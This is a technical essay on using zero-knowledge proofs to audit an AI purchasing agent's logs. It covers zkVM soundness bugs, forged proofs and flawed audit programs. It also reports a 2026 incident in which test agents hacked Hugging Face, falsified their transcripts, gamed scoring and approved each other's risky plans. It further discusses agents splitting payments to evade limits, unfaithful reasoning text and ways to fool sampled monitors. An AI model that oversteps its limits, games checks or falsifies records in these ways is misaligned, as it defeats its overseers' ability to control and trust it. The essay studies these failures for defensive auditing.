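In the zkVM fuzzing work, checking the equations around a changed value takes microseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. The testing software can therefore try many false values and run the real prover only on the few that pass. Halo2 has a tool that uses the shape of a circuit to estimate a proof's size and the work needed to produce it, though *Dev Tooling* advises comparing the estimate with a real proof.

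The operator should make at least one real proof of a full-sized log before promising a customer monthly reports. A mock run skips the steps that need the most memory, so a program that passes every mock test can still fail on the machine that generates the real proof.

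## How a real proof can still fail

Even if the operator has switched off every mock setting and the customer's own verifier accepts the proof, the log can still break the rule. This can happen if the proof system's equations lack a condition, the verifier skips a check, or the audit program tests something other than the rule. A sound proof can also fail by revealing parts of the log.

### A flag that is neither 0 nor 1

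Consider a circuit for a daily spending limit of $500, on a day when the agent made two payments, of $400 and $300. The bank signed the number of payments, so the operator can't leave one out. Each payment has a flag, p₁ or p₂, which should be 1 if the payment counts and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit requires that

- p₁ + p₂ = 2;
- T = 400p₁ + 300p₂;
- T is between 0 and 500.

An honest prover sets both flags to 1, gets a total of 700 and can't make a proof. A cheating prover sets p₁ to −1 and p₂ to 3. The flags still add up to 2, and T is −400 + 900 = 500, so all three conditions hold. The proof is valid, and the customer believes the agent spent $500.

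The circuit lacks the equation pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0, which would force each flag pᵢ to be 0 or 1. The equation would rule out −1 and 3, for example, because they make the left side −2 and −6. Software that follows the protocol never sets a flag to such values, so ordinary tests don't reveal that the equation is missing.

Such an error in a fixed circuit affects one rule, but a zkVM's equations describe a processor, so an error there affects every audit program that uses the faulty instruction.

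### Errors in SP1, RISC Zero and stwo-cairo

Researchers found several soundness errors in widely used zkVMs in 2025 and 2026. stwo-cairo is a proof system from the company StarkWare.

| Software | False statement that could pass | Found by | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 V3 | an unfinished run is complete, and its public output is correct | Aligned, LambdaClass and 3MI Labs; Succinct | SP1 Turbo (version 4) |
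| SP1 V3, through the Plonky3 library | false values from the execution trace are correct | Lev Soukhanov and Onur Kilic | SP1 Turbo |
| RISC Zero 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 | an instruction used the right inputs | Christoph Hochrainer | 2.1.0 |
| RISC Zero 2.0.0 to 2.1.0 | a wrong result of a division is right | Veridise's Picus tool | 2.2.0 |
| RISC Zero before 2.3.2, and 3.0.0 to 3.0.2 | output from injected code came from the audit program | not named in the advisory | 2.3.2 and 3.0.3 |
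| SP1 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 | an invalid shard proof is valid | a participant in Succinct's bug bounty | 6.1.0 |
| stwo-cairo | a false result of a program is correct | Axiom | patch in 2026 |

The first RISC Zero error came from a missing constraint, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025). Many instructions read two registers (small storage slots in the processor) and write to a third. The equations let a prover use the second register's value in place of the first's. Suppose the audit program reports a violation if 50,000 is less than the payment in cents, and the payment is 90,000. A dishonest prover could make the program compare 90,000 with itself and report no violation.

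RISC Zero rated this error "Critical", while GitLab's entry lists it as medium and OSV's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) as low. A customer should therefore read what an error allows rather than rely on its score. The division error also has a low score, but Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-54873 risc0-zkvm* describes signed divisions for which either of two answers would be accepted, though only one was right. An audit program that converts currencies by division could have reported a false amount. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54873* (2025) lists the division error as published in August 2025.

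The SP1 V3 error in the table's first row concerned recursion. According to Guibas's *SP1 Security Update* for Succinct, a flag marks whether a combined proof covers a complete run, but parts of the verifier didn't check that flag. A program normally ties its public output to the proof just before it ends, so a prover that stopped the run early could skip this step and attach the answer "satisfied". The final proof for blockchains did include the check, so customers who accepted compressed proofs directly were more exposed.

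In October 2025, RISC Zero fixed an error in `sys_read`, the function a program uses to request its input. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61588* (2025), the machine supplying the input could write to any part of the program's memory and run its own code there. The operator supplies the log through this function, so it could have replaced the audit program's logic while the proof still carried that program's identity. All earlier versions had the error, including RISC Zero 1.0, which Lin and colleagues used for their chain of agent proofs.

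The SP1 error of April 2026 was also in recursion. A shard proof describes the size of its tables in two places, and the recursive verifier didn't check that the descriptions agreed. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) reports that nobody has shown a complete forgery based on this, but warns against relying on the lack of one.

The researchers did build a working attack on stwo-cairo. Axiom's modified prover forged proofs that the unmodified verifiers accepted, and Axiom reported the attack to StarkWare on 5 June 2026. Users of the Starknet blockchain lost nothing, because only approved parties can submit proofs there. That restriction would not protect the purchasing agent's customer, because the operator the customer distrusts is the one producing the proofs.

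### Claims missing from the hash

In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge is a hash of the prover's claims, so the prover has to fix those claims before it learns the challenge. If the hash leaves out one of them, the prover can change that claim afterwards.

For example, let A be the public answer, with 0 for "violated" and 1 for "satisfied", and let B be another value that the prover supplies. Suppose the hash yields the challenges 4 and 2, and the verifier checks that 4A + 2B = 16. An honest prover has A = 0 and B = 8. If the hash doesn't cover A and B, a dishonest prover can set A to 1 and solve for B = 6, which passes the check because 4 + 12 = 16. If the hash covered them, changing A would change the challenges.

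OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this error in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The real equations are longer, but in most cases a cheating prover only had to solve a small set of linear equations. OtterSec challenges readers to use the flaw in Jolt and Nexus to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, even though none exists. The Plonky3 error in SP1 V3 was of the same type.

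The repair took one or two lines of code in each system. Four teams fixed the error within a week of the report, but Expander's team took about three months and Ceno's about four. OtterSec argues that the mistake recurs because academic papers usually describe a live exchange and don't specify what to hash. Developers of one component may also assume that another component hashes a value. Jolt's verifier later had a related problem. It accepted an intermediate value without checking that the value followed from the prover's previous message, according to zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim*.

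Attackers have exploited weaknesses in verifiers. Rekt News' *Default Settings* refers to an attack on FoomCash, a cryptocurrency project that had misconfigured its Groth16 verifier.

### What systematic testing finds

*Arguzz* presents a tool that combines two equivalent programs into one with a known output, runs it in a zkVM and injects faults, as a cheating prover might. The tool found eleven bugs in three of six zkVMs. RISC Zero paid a $50,000 bounty for one of them, in software that auditors had already reviewed. zkSecurity used a different tool to find seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. These were correctness or completeness bugs, which often risk preventing an honest prover from proving a true statement.

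Random testing can miss a rare false value. Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026) search more systematically in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*. For a given program and input, a zkVM's equations should allow exactly one execution trace. If they allow two, a dishonest prover can choose the false one, and if they allow none, an honest prover can't produce a proof. In the paper's smallest example, a program adds 3 and 1, but the equations don't tie the result to these inputs, so they accept 7 as well as 4.

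The ZEBRA tool starts with a range of possible values for each unknown cell and uses the equations to narrow it. If the equations encode addition correctly, the range for the sum of 3 and 1 narrows to 4. If a range stays wide, ZEBRA splits it and discards any part that can't satisfy the equations. It continues until it finds a second trace, rules one out or runs out of time.

ZEBRA flagged 13 problems in Pico, SP1, Sphinx, Valida and Ziren. Two were known design choices, and the other eleven were new. Developers had confirmed six of the new ones and fixed three when the paper appeared. Six of the eleven were in Valida, so these totals are weak evidence about the best-known systems. One of the Valida bugs let a proof of an empty run pass verification for any program. Sphinx had another critical bug, which let a prover end a short run early. The remaining four, including the only new one in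 SP1, affect only malformed programs. In these programs, the counter that tracks the next instruction grows so large that it wraps around to zero, which looks like a normal ending.

Takahashi and colleagues also ran Arguzz on each of these systems for six hours and found nothing. Arguzz alters how a program runs but lets the zkVM's honest software fill in the tables, whereas ZEBRA can change any cell, as a cheating prover could.

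A clean result from ZEBRA is limited because it verified only 61 of 127 instructions, and only for the inputs tested. ZEBRA doesn't check compilers, verifiers or leaks of private data, so it would not have found the missing claims that OtterSec reported.

### A valid proof for the wrong program

Even a flawless zkVM proves only what the audit program does. For example, in 2026 Google used the zkVM SP1 to prove facts about its secret quantum circuit. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), announcing a proof with better figures on every measure. The firm got those figures by exploiting memory and logic errors in Google's Rust program, without having a better circuit. Google corrected the program, and the errors did not affect its scientific claims.

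An audit program for the purchasing agent could fail in more ordinary ways. The bank might read the amount "1.000" as a thousand dollars, while the audit program reads it as one dollar. The duplicate `cents` field from the section on rules poses the same danger. The safest response is for the program to stop without producing a proof whenever an entry is ambiguous. Baird's *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, recommends this for invalid input in general.

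Storing numbers in too few bits can also cause errors. A programmer might store amounts in cents as 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,535, because the limit is $500, or 50,000 cents. A $900 payment, or 90,000 cents, would then become 90,000 − 65,536 = 24,464, and the program would approve it as a payment of $244.64. Rust's overflow checks detect sums that grow too large, if the developer turns on the checks for the finished program. Baird warns that they don't detect this kind of conversion, so the program has to check the amount before converting it.

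The most damaging mistake would probably be to read the entries and the log root as separate inputs without checking that they match. The program could then check 10,000 invented entries and publish the genuine November root beside the answer "satisfied". To prevent this, the program has to recompute the root from the entries it checks. Similarly, if the program accepts any key as the bank's public key through a private input, the operator can create its own key and sign false receipts with it. Baird's remedy for values that a program can't validate is to make them public, so that the verifier can compare them with a trusted source.

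Responsibility for an error isn't always clear. A program that calls SP1's halt instruction directly can end before tying its public output to the proof. Aligned, LambdaClass and 3MI Labs reported this as a vulnerability, and LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two flaws that together allow false proofs. Guibas replies that this behaviour is not a vulnerability by itself, because developers are responsible for writing safe programs and have no reason to call the instruction directly. A false answer would pass either way, so the dispute makes no difference to the customer.

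Even if the auditors' source code is correct, a faulty library or compiler can make the proven program wrong. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* reports that an AI auditing tool found a flaw in a library for OpenVM programs. The flaw let a prover forge any result of a pairing check, an operation that some signature schemes use. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) notes that Rust's developers compile code for a basic RISC-V processor before each release but may not test it.

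### Short proofs that reveal part of the log

Some zkVM proofs are short but not zero-knowledge, and the three-payment example from the section on rules shows how such a proof can leak a payment amount. The amounts 3, 5 and 9 lie on the polynomial x² − x + 3. Suppose the verifier asks for its value at x = 4, which is 15. For any three amounts v₁, v₂ and v₃, the value at x = 4 equals v₁ − 3v₂ + 3v₃, so a customer who knows that the first two amounts are 3 and 5 can calculate the third.

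To prevent this, the prover can add a random fourth value r to the column before committing. The value at x = 5 is then 4r − 6v₃ + 4v₂ − v₁, which reveals nothing about the amounts as long as r stays secret. Each further value the verifier sees requires more randomness. The randomness adds work and complexity, and some systems leave it out because their users only want short proofs.

SP1's core and compressed proofs don't guarantee privacy, so the operator should send the Groth16 version. Jolt has a verifier that zkSecurity calls "transparent/non-ZK", so the operator has to check which mode is in use. RISC Zero's description of its system as based on "zk-STARKs" doesn't show that every type of receipt hides its input. The operator should use the Groth16 wrapper here too, unless the vendor guarantees in writing that the unwrapped receipt is zero-knowledge.

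### How many bits of security

Cryptographers measure resistance to attack in bits. At 128 bits, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, more than any computer can perform. At 64 bits, a machine making a billion attempts per second would need about 585 years, but a thousand of them would need seven months.

In hash-based proofs such as STARKs, the verifier checks the prover's data at random positions, and each check is called a query. Suppose mathematicians have proven that a query misses a false column at most half the time, but conjecture that it misses only a quarter of the time. Each query then adds one bit of proven security, or two bits of conjectured security. With 64 queries, the system has 64 bits of proven security, or 128 bits if the conjecture is right.

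The Ethereum Foundation describes such a gap in its January 2026 overview, where relying on a conjecture would allow about half as many queries as the proven bounds require. The Foundation considers ordinary software bugs easier to exploit than this gap. That seems right for the purchasing agent, because cheating on a monthly audit is unlikely to be worth months of computing. But the customer should know whether a vendor's security figure is proven or depends on the conjecture.

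The Fiat–Shamir transform assumes that a real hash function is as unpredictable as a verifier's random choice. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this assumption fails for GKR, a standard protocol, whereas earlier counterexamples had used protocols designed to fail. Ceno and Expander both use GKR. The result doesn't by itself break systems based on other protocols, but it weakens the case for treating the assumption as harmless.

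Groth16, Bulletproofs and Pedersen commitments also depend on elliptic-curve problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could forge proofs or open a commitment to a different amount. Google's circuits would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, according to Symbolic Software (2026). Existing machines still have far fewer than that. Google's proof used Groth16, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it too.

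STARKs rely on hash functions and are not vulnerable to this quantum attack, but wrapping one in Groth16 to hide the log makes it vulnerable again. An attacker could forge proofs but could not uncover the hidden data, because Pedersen commitments and Groth16 proofs hide their contents even from unlimited computing power. A customer who may need a proof as evidence in twenty years should have an independent service timestamp it now, to show that it was made before quantum computers could forge it.

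### What the customer should ask for

The customer should first request the audit program's source code, with the exact compiler and library versions, to rebuild the program and confirm its identity. Someone who understands the payment format should then read the code, because a matching identity doesn't show that the program tests the right rule.

The customer also needs to know the proof type, the security level and the zkVM's version. It should check that version against the vendor's advisories when it accepts a proof and again later. Keeping up with advisories takes some attention. Succinct, for example, told its customers about the V3 errors through GitHub and Telegram, and Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that critics wanted more openness.

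Audit reports are useful if they cover the version in use, but they don't rule out errors. Two firms audited SP1 code before Succinct found a missing check in it. For important claims, the customer could ask for proofs from two different zkVMs, as the Ethereum Foundation proposes for its blockchain. Someone trying to cheat would then need an error in both. The two zkVMs should not share their main library. All five systems that Takahashi and colleagues tested use Plonky3, so an error in that library could affect any of them.

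Finally, the contract should specify what happens to old proofs after a fix. A proof from a faulty version is no longer good evidence, though its claim may still be true. After the `sys_read` fix, developers had to rebuild their programs, which gave the programs new identities. The operator would have to prove the November log again with the rebuilt program, against the same witnessed root. If the earlier estimate is right, that takes minutes on a graphics card for a log of this size.

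The operator can replace a proof about the whole log only if it still has every entry and salt, so it can't do this if it has since erased personal data from the log. The contract should therefore specify how long the operator must keep the log and whether the customer may treat a missing replacement as a failed audit.

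## Recorded facts and claims about what the agent did

Suppose the purchasing agent's log is accurate and complete, the audit program has no errors, and a valid proof shows that every network request went to a host on the agreed list. The customer, however, had asked the operator whether the agent leaked customer data. The proof concerns recorded facts, which are the contents of log entries, while an answer to the customer would be a semantic claim, a statement about what the agent's actions meant, caused or were for.

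### From bytes to intent

One entry records that the agent sent a delivery company a file with 300 customers' addresses. The customer might want to know any of six things about it.

| Statement | Does the proof cover it? | What else the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The committed bytes satisfy the rule: the host field holds a listed name | yes | a sound proof system and a correct audit program |
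| 2. The entry says that this agent sent this request | partly | a description of the log format, and a key that only this agent can use |
| 3. The agent really sent it | no | the delivery company's records, or a recorder outside the agent's control |
| 4. It had an effect: the company received and stored the addresses | no | evidence from the company's systems |
| 5. This amounted to a leak | no | the contract, the law and somebody to apply them |
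| 6. The agent meant to leak the data | no | tests of the same model in similar situations, and information about its training |

If the customer trusts the delivery company, the operator can extend a proof to statement 3 by adding the company's signed receipt to the witness. This also works for statement 4 if the receipt records that the company stored the file.

It doesn't work for statement 5, because the entry, the host and the receipt can be identical whether or not the agent leaked data. Sending the addresses is ordinary business if the 300 customers are waiting for parcels, but probably a leak if they cancelled their orders last week. Statement 6 is separate from statement 5, because an agent can leak data by mistake, or try to leak it and fail.

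A claim that the agent did *not* leak anything is even harder to verify, because the customer needs an answer for every request and evidence that no request is missing from the log.

### Sorting the findings of an investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of an unsanctioned message board the agents had used to communicate. Their findings show which statements a zero-knowledge proof could cover, although the investigation didn't involve such proofs.

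| Finding | How the investigators got it | Could it be a predicate? |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | a text search that matched 1,196 transcripts | yes |
| They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | text patterns, and an estimate for unclassified entries | yes, once a rule says what counts as one message |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | an AI model's labels | only with an exact definition of "attacked" |
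| 97 of 100 agents wanted information about how their tasks were scored | an AI model's reading of their reasoning | no |

OpenAI could have committed to the transcripts and proven that exactly 1,196 of them contain the board's address. This might have been useful to outsiders, because OpenAI treated parts of the material as trade secrets and let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. But the proof would cover only the text of the transcripts. Saying that an agent "used the board" would still be an interpretation, since an agent could come across the address without posting anything.

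The number of messages depends on how one groups the board's entries. The board held about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that the remaining entries contained a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files. A predicate can't include an estimate, so it would need a fixed rule for joining fragments, and its total would probably differ slightly.

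To arrive at the figure of 700, an AI model searched the transcripts for attacks on Hugging Face and for activities that clearly served the attack, such as looking for exposed passwords or keys online. The definition "sent at least one request to Hugging Face with a stolen key" would be exact, but it would leave out an agent that only assigned work to others. The definition can greatly change the result. One search found that at least 20 percent of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the share at around 50 percent.

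Motives are harder for a program to check. An AI model tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It gave 97 tags for information about scoring, 89 for finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 for helping other agents. It also judged the main motive to be understanding the scoring for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and had no time to check the tags in detail. A proof could show that the scoring tag appears 97 times, but not that the tags describe the agents' motives correctly.

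Investigators could learn more about a model's motives by running it again under changed conditions, for example with the scoring software freely available, to see whether it still attacks. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

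Even the countable findings depend on how accurate and complete the records are. Names on the board were only text, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. To estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, the investigators searched them for the actions that wrote 100 random messages from the board, and found 93. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some commands or their results, apparently as small tests.

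### Three requirements and the rules that stand in for them

The customer wants proof that the agent did not leak customer data, but the operator can prove only that the agent sent requests only to listed hosts. Suppose the agent orders gifts from a listed supplier and pastes a list of clients, with their account numbers, into the delivery notes. The operator's claim is true, but the data has leaked. The claim can also be false when nothing has leaked. If a supplier moves to a web address that isn't on the list yet and the agent fetches a price list from it, the agent has contacted an unlisted host, although no customer data left the company.

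The operator could add a rule that no request contains a name or account number from the customer database. This would catch the pasted list, but not a note about "the dentist on Mill Road who owes us $4,000". A stricter rule could require that the agent never received any customer data. An agent can't leak data it doesn't have, so if the log is complete, passing this rule guarantees that the requirement is met. But the rule also prevents useful work, such as arranging deliveries, which requires addresses. Rules strict enough to guarantee a requirement usually also fail many harmless logs.

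The claim **"every payment had human approval"** becomes the predicate "an approval entry comes before every payment". Approval can become a formality, as it did in the OpenAI incident, where agents asked one another for approval rather than people. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. If the purchasing agent's software writes "approved" whenever a manager hasn't objected within 40 seconds, the predicate holds for payments that no person considered.

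Another agent acted on a signed message and posted that it had done so "per SIGNED" authorization, apparently without checking the signature. The relation being proved can include that check by requiring a valid signature from a manager's key. The proof then shows that somebody with access to the key approved the payment, but not that the manager read the request. A manager who approves sixty requests in a minute probably hasn't read them all.

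The opposite failure, in which a true claim can't be proved, can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a manager approves a payment by phone at 10:00, the agent pays at 10:05, and the manager records the approval at 10:20. The manager approved the payment in time, but the log can't be used to prove it because the approval is recorded after the payment.

The claim "the agent stayed within its task" becomes the predicate "the agent used only listed tools", which an agent can satisfy even when it departs from its task. OpenAI gave its agents access to a service for installing software packages, which would have been on any list of permitted tools, and the agents used it to exchange messages about cheating on their tasks. A purchasing agent could likewise use its listed search and payment tools to buy 500 chairs when asked for 50. An agent that stays within its task can also fail the predicate,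 for example by using an unlisted currency converter to compare two quotes for the chairs.

Comparing each purchase with the written order would be a better test, since item, quantity and price are exact. This works for "buy 50 chairs" but not for "keep the office stocked", where somebody has to judge whether a purchase made sense. Gopalakrishna notes that his system can bind and audit the inputs and outputs of such a judgment, but can't make the judgment itself provable.

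### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include this text. An entry might read, "The manager approved this order, so I can pay." A proof can show that this sentence appears before the payment in the committed log. A proof of the model's computation, if it were practical to produce, would show that the model generated the sentence. Neither proof would show that the sentence gives the model's actual reason for paying, or that the manager approved the order.

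In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how well a model's reasoning text reflects what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so about 39 percent of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that reasoning text can be coherent and still omit something that determined the answer.

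Much of the reasoning in the July 2026 transcripts was candid. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to falsify their own reasoning to fool the scoring software and found none, although many wanted to falsify the record of their actions. They aren't sure why, but one explanation they offer is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the models may not have learned to treat it as affecting their score.

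If that explanation is right, the text was informative partly because nobody rewarded or punished the agents for it. If an operator submits reasoning text to auditors and then selects or trains its models based on the results, the text could become less informative, because the models might learn to write acceptable reasons without acting differently.

Some passages in the transcripts were so compressed that the investigators marked parts as unclear. One agent wrote that it would keep its promise to run an experiment that was likely to make it fail its own task, but the investigators' notes don't establish whether it ran the experiment. Text that agents wrote for others could also be false. One agent described a malicious change it submitted to a private Hugging Face repository as temporary network diagnostics. An audit program that searched such descriptions for suspicious words would have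 found none.

Not finding something in an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence too. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but they say their searches could have missed stronger cases. I would use written reasoning to help decide where to look, then compare it with records that the agent didn't write.

### Exact duties and false records

Proofs about narrow rules can be useful because many duties are already exact. Banks and brokers set limits on clients' orders, shops may not sell certain goods to anyone under eighteen, and the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping certain logs. Gopalakrishna points out that "Is this person over eighteen?" and "Is this order within the client's limit?" are the same kind of question to a proof system. Chiesa and colleagues give a less exact example, whether an employee is "fit to work at heights", which depends on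 a physician's judgment of medical records.

Statement 5 in the table needs no separate judgment when the contract states the duty exactly. If the contract forbids any single payment above $500, a payment of $501 is a breach. The customer still needs evidence that the log entries match real payments.

A narrow proof also has value when the record behind it is false. If an operator commits to an entry for $90 and proves that the entry satisfies a rule, it has made a precise statement on a known date, which leaves less room to argue about meaning than a promise that "our agent follows your policy". If the bank's statement shows $900, the customer can point to a specific false record, and the contract can set a penalty for it.

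Whether the penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of discovery. If a false entry is worth $10,000 to the operator and has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to make the lie unprofitable on average. Zero knowledge reduces the chance of discovery because the customer never sees the entries and can't notice an odd one. The contract should therefore let an independent auditor demand individual entries in a dispute and check them against the witnessed root.

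A penalty gives the operator a reason to supervise the agent. It doesn't affect the agent itself, so it doesn't stop an agent that misreads its instructions or finds a way around them.

### Acting around a known rule

An agent can get around the $500 limit by buying a $900 machine with two payments of $450. Every log entry is true and the predicate holds. The agent doesn't have to be malicious, since it might treat the limit as a technical obstacle to finishing its task. If the customer adds a daily limit per supplier, the agent can pay half one day and half the next.

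In the OpenAI incident, the agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. The agents concluded from a research paper about the test that the scoring software would read their transcripts to check whether they had complied. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out in a forbidden way. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on projects to make their results look legitimate or to interfere with the scoring.

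Some of them also warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they thought an agent would be disqualified if an answer appeared in its transcript. This is more troubling for auditors than the falsified commands, because an agent that followed the warning would leave an accurate transcript, and neither a hash chain nor an outside recorder would detect anything wrong. The agent would have changed its behaviour to suit the expected check, while the group went on trying to cheat.

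An operator has more ways to evade a rule than its agent does. Without making a false log entry, it can give large purchases to a second agent whose log the contract doesn't cover, or make them with a tool called "settle" when the rule applies only to "pay". The customer can close the second loophole by defining a payment as any withdrawal shown on the account's bank statement, whatever the tool is called.

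How much this weakens the case for narrow rules depends on what the customer wanted. If the customer wanted a limit on single payments, two payments of $450 comply with it, and the proof is as good as before. If the customer wanted to prevent unapproved purchases above $500, the limit only approximates that goal, and it becomes less informative once the agent or the operator has a reason to get around it. Privacy makes this worse because a customer who receives only the answer "satisfied" can't see two payments of $450 to the same supplier a minute apart, which anyone reading the log would notice.

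The customer can respond by asking questions that nobody knew in advance. Since the November root was fixed in November, the customer can ask in December how many payments were between $450 and $500, or what the largest total paid to one supplier in any week was. Forty payments just below the limit and only three between $400 and $450 would call for an explanation. The agent can't have adapted to a rule that nobody had written yet, though a surprise question probably works only once.

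The best protection against leaks through repeated answers is to fix every question in the contract, which rules out surprise questions. As a compromise, the contract could fix only the number of surprise questions, say two a month, and the form of the answers. The operator would reveal a little more about its log each month, and the customer would have some chance of catching an agent that follows the wording of the rules but not their purpose.

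## Putting a judgment inside the proof

In November, the purchasing agent wrote delivery notes for 200 orders. The customer wants assurance that the agent never told a courier more about a person than the delivery required. "Ring twice, the dentist is hard of hearing" is probably fine, although it mentions somebody's health, but "The dentist still owes us $4,000" reveals something the courier doesn't need to know. A list of forbidden words can't reliably separate the two kinds of note, so the rule needs a judge, either a person or a model, whose opinion settles each case.

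In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, the judgment stays outside the proof, and auditors use proofs about a model as input to their own decision on compliance. Doing the same here would require the auditor to read the notes, which the operator wants to hide. The operator can instead prove that a verdict follows from the judge's findings, prove that a particular model produced the verdict, or ask the judge to sign the verdict.

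### Proving only the last step

Mnemom's monitoring product splits a judgment into two stages, according to Garden. A language model first reads an agent's written reasoning and its "Alignment Card", a statement of the agent's values and limits, and lists any concerns with their categories and severity. A short program then applies fixed weights and thresholds to this list and returns "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation". A RISC Zero proof covers the short program but not the language model.

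Suppose a similar program for delivery notes adds 2 points for a name, 3 for a health detail and 5 for a debt, and reports a violation at 5 points or more. If the model finds the dentist's debt, the total is at least 5, so nobody can prove the verdict "clear" from that finding. But if the model overlooks the debt and lists nothing, the total is 0 and the proof of "clear" is valid. Garden acknowledges this limit and compares the proof to evidence that an auditor followed a stated method, which may still miss things.

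He puts the cost at about $0.005 per proof. That is plausible, since $0.005 pays for 18 seconds on a machine that rents for $1 an hour, and small RISC Zero programs took 14 to 28 seconds in Wei and colleagues' tests.

Garden also claims that the proofs remove the need to trust that Mnemom ran the analysis, which goes too far. The list of concerns enters the proof as private input, and nothing in his description ties that list to a run of any model. Mnemom could write an empty list by hand and prove "clear". Its signature on the verdict is only the company's word that the list is genuine. The weights and thresholds are private inputs too, so unless the program publishes them or their hash, a dishonest prover could set the threshold for a violation too high to ever be reached.

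Along with the verdict, Mnemom's certificates give the categories of concern, a confidence score and a summary of the reasoning. A summary such as "the note mentions a client's debt" could reveal what the operator wanted to hide.

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, also hides the rule. It defines an interface for proving that a committed policy permits a proposed action, without disclosing the policy on the blockchain. The proof comes before the action, so it can stop a payment. As with hidden contract terms, the customer needs a separate reason to trust the policy.

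### Who draws the sample

Mnemom proves every "boundary violation" verdict and a random 10 percent of the others. Suppose a dishonest monitoring service changes k verdicts from "boundary violation" to "clear" but leaves the findings unchanged. None of the false verdicts can have a valid proof, so the fraud is detected if the sample includes at least one of them. If each verdict has an independent 10 percent chance of selection, the sample misses all k with probability 0.9ᵏ.

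| False "clear" verdicts | Chance that the sample misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 44 | 1% |

The sample would probably expose a service that falsified verdicts routinely, but not one that did it once to hide a single serious leak.

A service that wants to please an operator has a reason to fake a "clear" verdict but not a violation. Mnemom proves every violation but only one in ten "clear" verdicts, so a service that changes a violation to "clear" also makes the verdict much less likely to be proved. Proving every violation mainly protects the agent's owner, who can check that an accusation follows from the findings.

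At this price, there is little reason to sample. Proofs for all 200 notes would cost $1, and a verdict on each of the log's 10,000 tool calls would cost $50.

Garden says that the system chooses which verdicts to prove after the analysis has finished, so the choice can't affect the verdicts that the analysis software produces. This helps if an intruder has tampered with that software, but not if the company running the analysis also draws the sample. Garden doesn't say who draws it. A dishonest company could repeat the draw until the sample missed every false verdict. With 22 false verdicts, this would take about ten attempts on average.

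The customer can prevent this by taking part in the draw:

1. The service commits to all verdicts and findings, and log witnesses sign the root.
2. The customer sends a random number r.
3. The service must prove every verdict i for which the hash H(r ‖ i) is divisible by 10. A missing proof counts as a failure.

Computing r from the root would be weaker, because the service could keep changing one salt and recomputing the root until it got a favorable r. Even a fair draw wouldn't reveal invented findings, because the proofs of verdicts based on them are valid.

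### Proving that a model gave the verdict

The operator can rule out invented findings by proving the judge model's computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this verifiable inference. For the delivery notes, the public input would contain the log root, the instructions to the judge, the verdict and a commitment to the model's parameters. The witness would contain the notes. If the model is secret, the witness would also contain its parameters, and the customer would know only one thing about the model, that it judged every note.

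A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer's computation separately. The system commits to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, so a prover can't replace them. The verifier accepts if every proof is valid for the published model and the commitments match. For a model with 12 layers, the proofs take up about 83 kilobytes.

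Some steps in a model use functions, such as exponentials, that would need many equations, so the prover looks up their values in 16-bit tables instead. This changes the model slightly, but its perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, shifts by less than 0.0001. The system always hides the parameters and intermediate values from the verifier. It can also hide the input, which an operator with confidential notes would need.

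### The cost of proving a model's run

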